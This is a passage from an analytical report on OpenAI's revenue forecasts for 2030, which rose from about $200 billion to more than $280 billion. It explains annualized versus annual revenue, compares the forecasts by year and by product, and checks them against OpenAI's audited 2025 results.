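# OpenAI's 2030 revenue forecast and its rise from about $200 billion to more than $280 billion

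## What the two figures are and the terms needed to read them

In September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, was forecasting about $200 billion of revenue for 2030. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion.

Both figures come from press reports. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the $200 billion in its summary of the September 2025 forecast. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, repeated it that November in an article based on documents that The Wall Street Journal had obtained. For the February 2026 forecast, Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, relied on one unnamed person. The difference between the two forecasts is at least $80 billion, or 40%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. In *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts*, The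 Information, a subscription technology news site, put the increase at about 27%, but that percentage is for five years of sales combined, while the 40% is for 2030 alone.

### What OpenAI sells

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the company's lines of business in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The first she listed is the consumer subscription, a monthly fee for a better version of ChatGPT than the free one. One such plan, ChatGPT Go, costs $8 a month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. Companies buy workplace subscriptions for their staff, and OpenAI has added charges to these that rise with use. In July 2026, Friar told employees that ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex were among the products driving growth, Quartz (2026) reported.

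Software developers can connect their own programs to OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface), and they pay according to how much they use. A bank could build a customer-service assistant this way without buying any ChatGPT subscriptions.

Advertising and hardware are newer. Ghaffary noted that OpenAI had only recently begun testing advertisements on some users when the February 2026 forecast came out. OpenAI also wants commissions on what people buy through ChatGPT. It is working on hardware with the design company of Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, and in early 2026 it had several products in development, including a smart speaker. The first product could ship in spring 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

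Each type of revenue is calculated differently, which matters for testing a forecast. Subscription revenue is the number of paying users times the price. API revenue is usage times a unit price, which can fall while usage grows. Advertising revenue depends mostly on free users.

### Annual and annualized revenue

Annual revenue is the total sales a company books in a calendar year. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue from a recent period, usually one month, scaled up to a full year.

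A hypothetical company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $2 billion over a year. Its average month brings in about $1.5 billion, so its annual revenue, the amount customers actually spent that year, is about $18 billion. Its last month brings in $2 billion, so its annualized revenue at the end of the year is $24 billion, which is what customers would spend over the next twelve months if monthly sales stayed at $2 billion.

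Faster growth widens the gap. If monthly sales had tripled to $3 billion, the company would have ended the year with annualized revenue of $36 billion but actual annual revenue of roughly $24 billion. The gap can be proportionally larger in real cases. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had actual revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025, while its published annualized figure was above $9 billion, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, Dong Jing's Chinese summary of an October 2026 Bloomberg report.

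Annualized revenue also depends on the period used to calculate it. Friar said ChatGPT's advertising business had annualized revenue of $2 billion before the 2026 holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping spike (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). A few days of heavy shopping may account for much of the increase. Some companies annualize a quarter instead of a month, and others add up the contracts they expect to bill over the coming year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) strictly means the part of sales that repeats, such as subscriptions, but journalists and OpenAI use the term loosely for the whole run rate.

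Investors follow run rate closely because, in a business that changes from month to month, an annual total is out of date by the time it appears. But the 2030 forecasts are for annual revenue, so the right comparison is a full year's sales. Starting from a year-end run rate makes the remaining growth look smaller than it is.

### Gross and net revenue

AI companies sell partly through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing power and offer the models alongside it. If a customer buys $1,000 worth of model use from a cloud provider, the provider might keep $200 and pass $800 to the AI company. Under gross accounting, the AI company records $1,000 in revenue and a $200 expense. Under net accounting, it records $800 in revenue. Revenue is a fifth lower under net accounting, but profit is the same because the company has $800 left before its own costs either way.

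Anthropic uses the gross method for sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains with the help of the accounting professor Francine McKenna that both approaches comply with US accounting rules. The method depends on the company's role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

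Neither Smith nor Ghaffary says how the 2030 figures were accounted for. OpenAI counts its present partner sales net, so it presumably forecasts them net as well. The accounting basis matters most in comparisons with Anthropic, whose revenue would be smaller under OpenAI's method.

### Compound growth and cash burn

The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly growth that would carry a starting figure to an end figure:

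growth rate = (end figure ÷ starting figure)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

If a company's revenue grows from $10 billion to $80 billion in three years, it has multiplied by eight. The cube root of eight is two, so the compound annual growth rate is 100%, equivalent to doubling every year. The period from 2025 to 2030 counts as five years because it contains five annual steps. The formula uses only the first and last figures, so a company that had flat revenue for two years and then grew eightfold in the third would have the same rate.

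The growth rate is also sensitive to the starting figure. If the invented company above wants $180 billion of annual revenue in five years, it needs to grow about 58% a year from its annual revenue of $18 billion. Someone who wrongly starts from the annualized $24 billion gets about 50%. In an early use of the measure on OpenAI in April 2025, Battelle (2025) calculated in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* that going from under $4 billion in 2024 to a forecast $129 billion in 2029 meant growth of more than 100% a year, and called the projection "fantasy".

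Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it receives in a period. It is smaller than total spending, and it differs from an accounting loss, which includes costs that use no cash at the time, such as shares given to employees. An AI company's large expenses are training new models and inference, which means running a trained model to answer users.

Some press reports confuse spending with cash burn. Wong (2025), in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, described $115 billion as OpenAI's projected spending, yet the same article reports that the company expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing alone from 2025 through 2030. Smith and The Decoder both treat the $115 billion as cash burn, and the yearly figures support them. The Decoder lists the burn in OpenAI's forecast from that period as $9 billion, $17 billion, $35 billion, $47 billion and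 $8 billion for 2025 through 2029. These add up to $116 billion, which matches the $115 billion allowing for rounding.

### Forecasts, targets and figures shown to investors

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen if certain assumptions hold. An internal target is a level that managers want their staff to reach, and they may set it high on purpose. OpenAI wanted one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and had 910 million when The Decoder wrote about its February 2026 forecast. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) was 33% in 2025, below its target of 46%. Its 2025 revenue was $100 million above its forecast, but this is weak evidence about 2030, since a forecast for a year already well under way is far easier to meet than one five years out.

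Journalists do not always distinguish forecasts from targets. Cyprus Mail (2025), drawing on Reuters, reported that OpenAI was "aiming for" $13 billion of revenue in 2025, while Smith reported that it anticipated the same amount.

A figure shown to investors is usually a forecast, but the company presenting it wants their money. When Ghaffary reported the $280 billion figure, OpenAI was close to finalizing the first part of a funding round likely to raise more than $100 billion, at a valuation that could exceed $850 billion, so it had a reason to pick favorable assumptions. The forecast could still have been sincere, because OpenAI also warned the same investors of much higher cash burn, which a company would be unlikely to invent to please them. The figure of more than $280 billion is best read as what OpenAI thought it could defend to investors in February 2026. The reporting doesn't establish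 that its managers thought $280 billion was the most likely outcome.

### Why the figures come from unnamed sources

A company whose shares trade on a US stock exchange must publish audited accounts. OpenAI was private when it made both forecasts, so it did not have to. It gave its numbers to shareholders and prospective investors in confidence, and some people who saw them talked to reporters or passed documents on. Ghaffary's source asked for anonymity "to discuss private matters". Friar's remarks to staff in July 2026 became public through a partial transcript that the broadcaster CNBC reviewed. By contrast, anyone can read Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The company signs such a filing, but regulators do not vouch for its accuracy, according to its cover.

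This makes the figures hard to check, and repeated coverage doesn't confirm them. Wong's article on the $115 billion was a Bloomberg story that appeared in Fortune, and all of it traced back to one report by The Information, which had not explained how or when OpenAI informed its shareholders. Reuters, relaying another report by The Information, said it could not verify the numbers independently. The February 2026 forecast is better supported because CNBC published it first and Bloomberg then had its own source, although both sources may have been looking at the same investor presentation.

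In autumn 2026, press reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue differed by about $20 billion. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that it was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times put it close to $50 billion, citing documents shared with OpenAI's financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collected conflicting explanations. The Financial Times reported that investors had tried to restate OpenAI's sales to compare them directly with Anthropic's. The Information's source traced the $70 billion to a single investor, who estimated it after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors,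 but a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI.

The single-investor account fits the numbers, though this explanation is a reconstruction. Earlier reports had put annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion. But Friar measured the 70% growth from the end of June, so adding it to a mid-August figure would count several weeks of growth twice. The mid-August figure also included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

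Even without the documents, a reader can ask when each figure dates from, whether it is annual or annualized, who had a reason to supply it, and whether it fits the others arithmetically. This report applies those questions first to the forecasts, year by year and product by product, then to the 2025 revenue they start from and the growth rate they imply. It next examines the consumer and business lines, and the computing capacity and money that the forecast needs. Finally, it checks the forecast against OpenAI's 2026 revenue and the forecasts the company has made since.

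## Comparing OpenAI's forecasts by year and by product

In early 2025 OpenAI forecast $174 billion of revenue for 2030. It raised that forecast by 15% in September 2025, to about $200 billion, and by roughly 41% in February 2026, to more than $280 billion. In September OpenAI also raised its forecasts for most of the later years by a similar percentage. In February it barely changed its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and added most of the extra revenue to 2030.

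### Where each forecast came from

The Information published the $174 billion figure in April 2025, in an article credited to its reporter Sri Muppidi that was mainly about 2029. A 23 April post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029*, reproduces the article's opening. OpenAI had told some current and potential investors to expect revenue of $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030, and The Information had seen documents with those numbers. CTech's *OpenAI eyes $13B in revenue this year, $174B by 2030* also attributes the figures to data that OpenAI gave potential investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* gives the yearly figures and dates the projections to winter 2025, so they were probably a few months old when they became public.

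Battelle, writing that same month, used $129 billion for 2029. The $125 billion figure is safer to use because it appears in all three accounts of The Information's report and matches the sum of The Decoder's product figures for 2029.

The September 2025 forecast also came from The Information, on Friday 5 September. Muppidi's article was about cash burn, but it opened by reporting that ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected half a year earlier. The sourcing is weaker than in April because The Information cited no source, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025). The Decoder took the $200 billion figure from the same report, along with a full table by year and product.

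Smith's November article in Fortune (2025) only partly confirms the $200 billion forecast, because Smith used The Information's cash burn figure alongside The Wall Street Journal's documents. The article's figures predated OpenAI's latest computing deals, which suggests that the November documents contained the September forecast rather than a newer one.

Four news organizations reported the February 2026 forecast on Friday 20 February. CNBC was first, and both Bloomberg and Reuters credited it. In the Reuters story, Babu and Rooprai cited CNBC's report that OpenAI expected more than $280 billion in 2030 revenue, split almost equally between its consumer and enterprise units. Reuters' own source supplied only OpenAI's 2025 results and its planned spending on computing, so the story adds no evidence for the $280 billion. Bloomberg's story does add evidence, because Ghaffary's source also gave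 the revenue figure.

Most of the detail comes from The Information, where Muppidi and Stephanie Palazzolo took the 27% increase directly from OpenAI's financial forecasts. A headline on its website gave the same increase in dollars, $141 billion through 2030. The Decoder then relayed the figures for 2026, 2027 and each product in 2030.

Later reports give more exact figures than "more than $280 billion." The Decoder's product figures add up to $282.5 billion, and in April 2026 Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, gave the total as $284 billion. The calculations below use $282 billion unless noted, and using $284 billion would not change any of the conclusions. OpenAI has since raised its 2030 forecast to $350 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

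### Year by year

The table gives annual revenue in billions of dollars. The single-year figures come from The Decoder, except for the $174 billion. The 2030 figure in the last forecast is rounded from its product lines. The February entry for 2028 and 2029, the totals and the changes are calculations.

| Year | Early 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast | Change from September to February |
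|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 2027 | 54 | 60 | about 62 | +2 (3%) |
| 2028 and 2029 together | 211 (86 + 125) | 245 (100 + 145) | about 302 | +57 (23%) |
| 2030 | 174 | about 200 | about 282 | +82 (41%) |
| Five-year total | 468 | 535 | about 676 | +141 (26%) |

The $302 billion is derived from The Information's headline. The September 2025 forecast totals $535 billion for 2026 through 2030, and adding $141 billion brings it to $676 billion. Subtracting the $30 billion, $62 billion and $282 billion for the three known years leaves $302 billion for the other two.

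The split between 2028 and 2029 is guesswork. If revenue grew at a steady rate from 2027 through 2029, it would reach about $109 billion in 2028 and $193 billion in 2029. If OpenAI instead kept the proportions of its September forecast, the figures would be about $123 billion and $179 billion. Under either assumption, OpenAI raised its forecasts for both years, though by a smaller percentage than its forecast for 2030.

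The forecast of more than $280 billion is for 2030 alone. Babu and Rooprai's Reuters story says "by 2030", which could also mean all revenue up to that year, but OpenAI expected a far higher total over the five years, and Ghaffary wrote "in 2030".

In September 2025 OpenAI had added 3% to its forecast for 2026, 11% to 2027, 16% each to 2028 and 2029, and 15% to 2030. A company might well do this after finding that its business was running ahead of plan, which fits The Information's account of faster ChatGPT growth. In February OpenAI made much more lopsided changes, adding nothing to 2026, 3% to 2027, and 41% to 2030.

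Compounding explains very little of the increase in OpenAI's 2030 forecast. If OpenAI had applied the growth rates in its September forecast to the extra $2 billion of 2027 revenue, it would have forecast about $207 billion for 2030. The remaining $75 billion comes from assuming faster growth after 2027.

Most of the increase falls in the later years, about which OpenAI knew least. Its revenue in 2026 and 2027 would come largely from products it was already selling, often to existing customers. To meet the 2030 forecast, it would need a lot of revenue from businesses it had barely started in February 2026. Investors would also have to wait years to find out whether the higher figures were right.

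Peers objected to any revenue forecast reaching as far as 2030, and suggested that OpenAI stop giving them to investors. The objection applies to the $200 billion forecast as much as the $280 billion one. It carries some weight because the column appeared in the publication that had broken most of these stories. Peers also cited Jim Chanos, an analyst known for his skepticism, who had said in February that the projections were maybe "just guesses".

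A more favorable reading is that OpenAI may have been deliberately cautious about 2026 and 2027 while giving its real view of the later years, because a company that misses its forecast for the current year has to explain itself within months. The figures are also consistent with this reading, but not with the idea that OpenAI had sharply raised its near-term expectations and extrapolated from them.

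### How the increase can be both 27% and 41%

The 27% increase is for five years of sales combined, and OpenAI changed its forecasts for those years by very different amounts. The 41% increase is for 2030 alone. Applying 27% to 2030 gives $254 billion, well short of what CNBC and Bloomberg both reported. Applying it to 2026 gives about $38 billion, but OpenAI was still forecasting $30 billion for that year.

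The five-year figures are close to a 27% increase but don't match it exactly. An increase of $141 billion on $535 billion is 26.4%, and the September total would have to be about $522 billion for the increase to be exactly 27%. Rounding probably explains the gap, since The Decoder marks several of the September figures as approximate and the $13 billion difference is only about 2% of the five-year total.

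In September 2025, OpenAI's five-year total rose by 14% and its 2030 figure by 15%, so it hardly mattered which one a journalist quoted. It mattered a lot in February, because 2030 accounted for $82 billion, or about 58%, of the $141 billion total increase, while 2026 and 2027 together accounted for less than 2%.

### Product by product

OpenAI also changed its expectations about what it would sell. The early 2025 forecast depended heavily on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. OpenAI then planned to charge $2,000 to $20,000 a month for some of them. For 2029, it expected about $28 billion from agents, $50 billion from ChatGPT subscriptions, $22 billion from the API, and $25 billion from new products and free ChatGPT users.

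By September OpenAI had raised its 2029 forecast for ChatGPT to $70 billion and for new products and free users to $35 billion. It had cut its forecast for agents to $25 billion and for the API to $15 billion. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* reported cuts of $5 billion for the API over five years and $26 billion for agent products. The Decoder's two tables imply cuts of $16 billion for the API and $14 billion for agents from 2025 through 2029. The periods may differ and the tables are rounded, but OpenAI clearly expected more from ChatGPT and its free users and less from agents and developers.

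The February 2026 forecast uses different categories, and there are two versions of it, one from The Decoder and one from Salis, a writer for the website Aigazine, who also credits The Information. The amounts are for 2030, in billions of dollars.

| Product line | September 2025 forecast, The Decoder | February 2026 forecast, The Decoder | February 2026 forecast, Salis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90 | – | – |
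| Agents | 25 | – | – |
| New products and free users | 60 | – | – |
| Consumer business | – | 150 | 150 |
| ChatGPT for businesses | – | 70 | 78 |
| API | 25 | 47.5 | 40 |
| Hardware and other new products | – | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 200 | 282.5 | 284 |

The two February versions divide the revenue from businesses and developers differently. Salis gives $8 billion more to business subscriptions and $7.5 billion less to the API than the other version does. Salis's article may be unreliable, since it puts OpenAI's 2023 revenue at $18 billion when it was about $1 billion. But its product lines add up to exactly the $284 billion that Peers gave, so they may well come from a genuine breakdown. Salis also specifies that the API line includes sales through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Perhaps The Information published two breakdowns that split sales between business subscriptions and the API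 differently, but this is speculation. The two lines together come to about $118 billion in both versions, so the combined figure is more reliable than either line alone.

By The Decoder's figures, CNBC's "nearly equal" split between consumer and enterprise revenue is roughly right at best. Consumers account for $150 billion, or 53% of The Decoder's total. Business subscriptions and the API make up 42%, and hardware and other new products make up the remaining 5%. The split is nearly equal only if the new products count as enterprise revenue, which makes it 53% to 47%. But the products in development include a smart speaker, which is a consumer product. Counting all the new products as consumer revenue makes the split 58% to 42%. CNBC may have used different categories from The Decoder's, or it may have used "nearly" loosely.

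The September and February forecasts are harder to compare because only the API is listed separately in both. OpenAI appears to have raised its 2030 API forecast from $25 billion to between $40 billion and $47.5 billion. That would be a big reversal, about five months after it cut its API forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2029.

But the forecast no longer lists agents separately, so OpenAI must have moved that $25 billion to another line or dropped it. If it moved all of it into the API, the new API forecast should be compared with the earlier combined total of $50 billion, and it fell. If it moved the agents into ChatGPT, the API increase is real. The second possibility seems more likely, since OpenAI was already planning in early 2025 to build Operator, its first agent, more deeply into ChatGPT. But some agents also reach customers through the API, so the true increase could be smaller than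 the forecasts suggest.

The ChatGPT lines are even easier to misread, because the $90 billion and the $150 billion cover different things and are not earlier and later forecasts of the same consumer revenue. The $90 billion probably includes business subscriptions, which have no separate line in the September forecast. OpenAI took in about $2 billion from business customers in 2025, which is too much to fit into the $1 billion it was forecasting for agents that year, and the API line of about $2 billion already had to cover developers' payments. The $150 billion, as Salis notes, includes advertising, which OpenAI would have counted under free users in September.

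Splitting revenue into two broader categories avoids most of these problems. The first is everything customers pay for directly, through subscriptions, agents or the API. The second is revenue from free users, hardware and other new products. In the September 2025 forecast, 2030 revenue was $140 billion for the first category and $60 billion for the second.

Dividing the February 2026 forecast the same way requires separating advertising from the rest of the consumer business. Advertising accounts for about $100 billion of 2030 revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026), and Peers gave $102 billion. That leaves about $167 billion on the paid side and about $116 billion from advertising, hardware and other new products.

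By this estimate, customers' direct payments account for $27 billion of the increase in 2030, or about a third. Advertising and new products account for the other $56 billion or so. The true share of direct payments may be lower, because the consumer line could include shopping commissions. OpenAI counted those under free users in September, but this method would count them as direct payments.

### Subscription momentum as an explanation

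Ghaffary wrote that the new forecast reflected OpenAI's "strong momentum in subscription sales" to consumers and businesses. The article doesn't attribute this explanation to anyone, so it could come from the source, from OpenAI or from the reporter's own reading of events, and it should be tested against the figures.

OpenAI more than tripled its revenue in 2025 and finished slightly above its forecast. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in a memo in early 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by 10% a month, The Decoder reported. That rate is a poor guide to 2030. If Altman meant weekly users, another year of such growth would take ChatGPT from 910 million to about 2.9 billion, more than OpenAI's 2030 target of 2.75 billion. OpenAI must have expected growth to slow soon.

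The timing of the increase also counts against the explanation. Strong subscription sales in early 2026 should show up first in the forecasts for 2026 and 2027, which hardly changed. OpenAI may have raised its subscription forecasts for those years and lowered others by a similar amount, but the reported totals wouldn't show this.

Subscriptions don't account for much of the extra revenue in 2030 either. The consumer business comes to about $50 billion without advertising. Adding business subscriptions brings the total to between $120 billion and $128 billion, depending on whether The Decoder or Salis has the right split. In September, OpenAI expected $90 billion from ChatGPT, or $115 billion with agents, which the new subscription figures may include. Subscriptions therefore added between $5 billion and $38 billion to the forecast, less than half of the total increase of more than $80 billion.

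A higher user forecast may have contributed more to the increase. The early 2025 forecast assumed two billion weekly users in 2030, and the February 2026 target of 2.75 billion is 38% higher. More users would raise both subscription and advertising revenue, but advertising would benefit most directly because most people use ChatGPT without paying.

OpenAI may also have settled on higher spending first, then raised its revenue forecast enough to keep 2030 profitable in cash terms. In early 2025 it expected to take in $41 billion more cash in 2030 than it spent. The figure was $38 billion in September 2025 and $39 billion in February 2026. Over the same three forecasts, its expected 2030 revenue rose by $108 billion, from $174 billion to $282 billion, so its expected cash costs must have risen by about $110 billion. The forecasts would look the same if OpenAI had instead concluded that more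 computing capacity would let it sell more.

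## Checking the 2025 starting point

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, almost exactly what it had forecast that September. The 2025 result accounts for very little of the roughly $80 billion increase in its 2030 forecast. CNBC and Reuters reported that OpenAI had beaten a 2025 projection of $10 billion, but no source explains that projection.

### The audited result

The best evidence for 2025 appeared in June 2026, four months after the forecast. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* used audited financial documents to report revenue of $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. People familiar with the matter confirmed the audited figures for the Financial Times article *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. Zitron, an independent journalist, called OpenAI's financial condition "deeply concerning", so there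 is little reason to suspect that the revenue figure is inflated.

Some of OpenAI's 2025 revenue may have come from its own investors. Zitron says the Japanese investment group SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million that year and Microsoft paid it $303 million, but doesn't specify how much of this OpenAI booked as sales. If OpenAI booked the full amount, the two companies supplied about 9% of its revenue. Investors can be ordinary customers too, but their purchases are weaker evidence of wide demand than equal spending by unconnected buyers.

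### How far OpenAI beat its projections

OpenAI raised its 2025 revenue forecast several times. In September 2024 it expected $11.6 billion, a source told CNBC in a story carried by NBC New York. Friar later told CNBC that revenue could reach $11 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Says Company’s Revenue Could Reach $11 Billion*. In early 2025 the forecast was $12.7 billion, Quartz reported, citing Bloomberg. By September 2025 it was about $13 billion, which The Decoder put roughly $300 million above the earlier forecast, consistent with the $12.7 billion figure.

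The table compares each projection with the $13.1 billion result. The margins are calculations.

| Projection for 2025 | Revenue projected, $ billion | Margin of the result, $ billion | Margin, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection that CNBC and Reuters cited, date unknown | 10 | 3.1 | 31 |
| Friar to CNBC | 11 | 2.1 | 19 |
| September 2024 | 11.6 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Early 2025 forecast | 12.7 | 0.4 | 3 |
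| September 2025 forecast | 13 | 0.1 | 1 |

The September 2025 forecast is the right one for judging the 2030 increase because it contained the $200 billion figure. It was also harder to meet than the small margin suggests. OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to The Information, so it had to double its sales in the second half to reach $13 billion, and it took in about $8.8 billion.

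OpenAI burned $8 billion in cash in 2025, which was more than the $7 billion in the early 2025 forecast but less than the $9 billion in the September one. Reuters' source compared it with the $9 billion. Babu and Rooprai wrote that OpenAI "spent" the $8 billion, but its total costs for the year were $34 billion, including non-cash items such as computing credits from Microsoft.

OpenAI may have burned $1 billion less cash than it forecast in September because of when it paid its bills. Zitron found that OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, and moving a payment from December to January reduces the cash burned in the year that is ending. OpenAI's forecast may already have accounted for those debts. The lower cash burn is not a sign that serving customers had become cheaper than expected, because OpenAI's costs of running models quadrupled in 2025 and its gross margin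 missed its target.

### Where the $10 billion projection might come from

All the dated projections in the table are higher than $10 billion. If that figure came from an old budget, OpenAI probably drew up the budget before September 2024, when it was already expecting $11.6 billion. Judging the 2025 result against a plan that OpenAI had since replaced at least twice would be odd.

The $10 billion was possibly a cautious internal target. Companies sometimes give investors one number and hold managers to a lower one that they are confident of reaching. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) calls the $10 billion OpenAI's "own internal target", but it is summarizing the Financial Times report, which contains no such target, and it gives no other source. The phrase may be a rewording of the February stories.

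The figure could also be ChatGPT's revenue, taken from OpenAI's September 2025 forecast by someone who mistook it for the company's total. That forecast included almost $10 billion of revenue from ChatGPT and the $9 billion of cash burn that Reuters' source used as a target. Fortune reported that documents OpenAI gave investors that summer also showed a $9 billion loss, alongside $13 billion of sales.

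But the $9 billion doesn't rule out a cautious target. In early 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion and cash burn of $7 billion. If revenue had been only $10 billion and costs had stayed the same, the burn would have been $9.7 billion. If the costs of serving customers had instead fallen in line with sales, at OpenAI's 2024 gross margin of 40%, the burn would have been about $8.1 billion. A budget with $10 billion of revenue and $9 billion of cash burn is plausible because it falls between these two estimates.

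A source is less likely to have confused the figure with annualized revenue. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it had reached $10 billion in annualized revenue, counting ChatGPT's consumer and business products and the API (Fortune, 2025). A source would have had to mistake a level OpenAI had already reached for a projection.

All of these explanations are conjecture. The cautious target seems somewhat more likely than the mix-up, because Reuters' source compared both revenue and cash burn with a planned figure, as a company would when reviewing a year against its budget. The $200 billion forecast already included $13 billion for 2025, so the $10 billion was not its starting point, wherever that figure came from.

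### Annualized revenue at the end of 2025

In January 2026 Friar published a much larger figure for the same year: "$2B ARR in 2023, $6B in 2024, and $20B+ in 2025". "ARR" means these figures are annualized, but the abbreviation is easy to miss. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* said that OpenAI "made $20bn in 2025", which is about 50% more than its actual revenue that year.

The Information gave a more exact $21.4 billion for the end of the year, citing two people who knew the figures. OpenAI calculates this number by multiplying its last four weeks of revenue by 12, Muppidi reported. This slightly understates a full year, which has 13 four-week periods. The number implies that OpenAI took in about $1.78 billion in the last four weeks of 2025, or about $1.94 billion for a calendar month. The Financial Times put monthly revenue at $2 billion by the end of the year, which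 matches after rounding. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* put revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, so the year-end figure was not a brief December spike.

Annual revenue of $13.1 billion and annualized revenue of $21.4 billion are compatible. Friar's $6 billion for the end of 2024 is $500 million a month, and $21.4 billion is about $1.78 billion a month. Revenue would have to grow about 11% a month to get from the first figure to the second in twelve months. The table compares the revenue this steady growth would produce with what OpenAI took in.

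| Period in 2025 | Revenue with steady growth, $ billion | Reported revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Second half | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Full year | 12.8 | 13.1 |

The match is close, especially for a calculation that treats four weeks as a month. Growth during the year explains almost all of the gap between the annual and annualized figures, so there is no need to assume hidden revenue or unusual accounting.

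The Financial Times put revenue at the end of 2024 at $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion a year, which is below Friar's $6 billion. Steady growth from that level to $2 billion a month would have produced only about $3.5 billion in the first half of 2025, well below the reported $4.3 billion, so Friar's figure is the better guide. The $1 billion may be rounded down or may describe a slightly earlier quarter.

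### Altman's claim of "well more" than $13 billion

In late October 2025, Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, asked Altman on the BG2 podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*).

The Daily Upside took Altman to mean that revenue for all of 2025 would be well above $13 billion. On that reading the claim was wrong, because the audited figure was only $70 million, or about half a percent, above $13 billion. But the claim is correct if he meant annualized revenue. Assuming the steady growth calculated above, OpenAI took in about $1.4 billion in October, a yearly pace of roughly $17 billion. Altman's "we're doing" also fits a current pace better than a calendar-year total, but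 he didn't specify the measure, so the annualized reading is an inference.

Later in the episode, Gerstner suggested that OpenAI might pass $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029, and Altman interjected, "How about '27?" That was above the company's forecast even if he meant annualized revenue. OpenAI was then forecasting $60 billion for 2027 and $100 billion for 2028, which would put its annualized revenue near $80 billion at the end of 2027. Altman was either more optimistic than the forecast or teasing the host. The February 2026 forecast for 2027 was still only about $62 billion.

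Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the same podcast that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen. The revenue comparisons above are consistent with this, but OpenAI burned more cash in 2025 than it had forecast early that year. Nadella gave no figures, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

### How much the 2025 result explains

Raising the 2030 forecast by the same percentage as OpenAI's 2025 beat would not account for the full increase. Revenue beat the September 2025 forecast by less than 1%, which would add about $1.5 billion to the $200 billion. The 3% margin over the early 2025 forecast would add about $6 billion, but OpenAI had already taken most of that improvement into account in September. Even the 31% margin over the unexplained $10 billion figure would add only $62 billion, about $20 billion less than the actual increase.

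OpenAI kept its 2026 forecast at $30 billion, which is evidence against the 2025 result as the cause of the higher 2030 forecast, just as it was against subscription momentum. Because 2025 revenue came in slightly higher than forecast, the growth OpenAI expected in 2026 fell from 131% to 129%.

The year-end sales pace makes that $30 billion look cautious, though. Starting from $1.94 billion a month, OpenAI needed to grow only about 4% a month to reach it, compared with 11% a month during 2025. Growth would then have to rise to nearly 8% a month to reach $62 billion in 2027. Deliberate caution about the near term, the more favorable reading of the year-by-year forecasts, seems a more likely explanation than a planned slowdown and recovery, although a company could plan for one, perhaps because it was waiting for new data centers or products. If OpenAI was being cautious, the strong end to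 2025 may have made its managers more optimistic than their near-term forecasts suggest.

Optimism about 2026 does little to support a forecast for 2030. A year of rapid growth shows that many new customers signed up or existing ones spent more. Revenue in 2030 also depends on how long those customers stay, how much they eventually spend, and how many people are left to sign up. Figures showing that customers who joined in 2023 were still paying and spending more each year would help support the forecast, but the reports of the 2025 result don't include any.

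The 2025 result also can't be used to check the forecast for advertising, hardware and other new products, which account for about $56 billion of the increase in the 2030 forecast. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect any revenue from hardware and other new products until 2026, when it forecast about $100 million.

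## Working out the growth rate and comparing it with precedents

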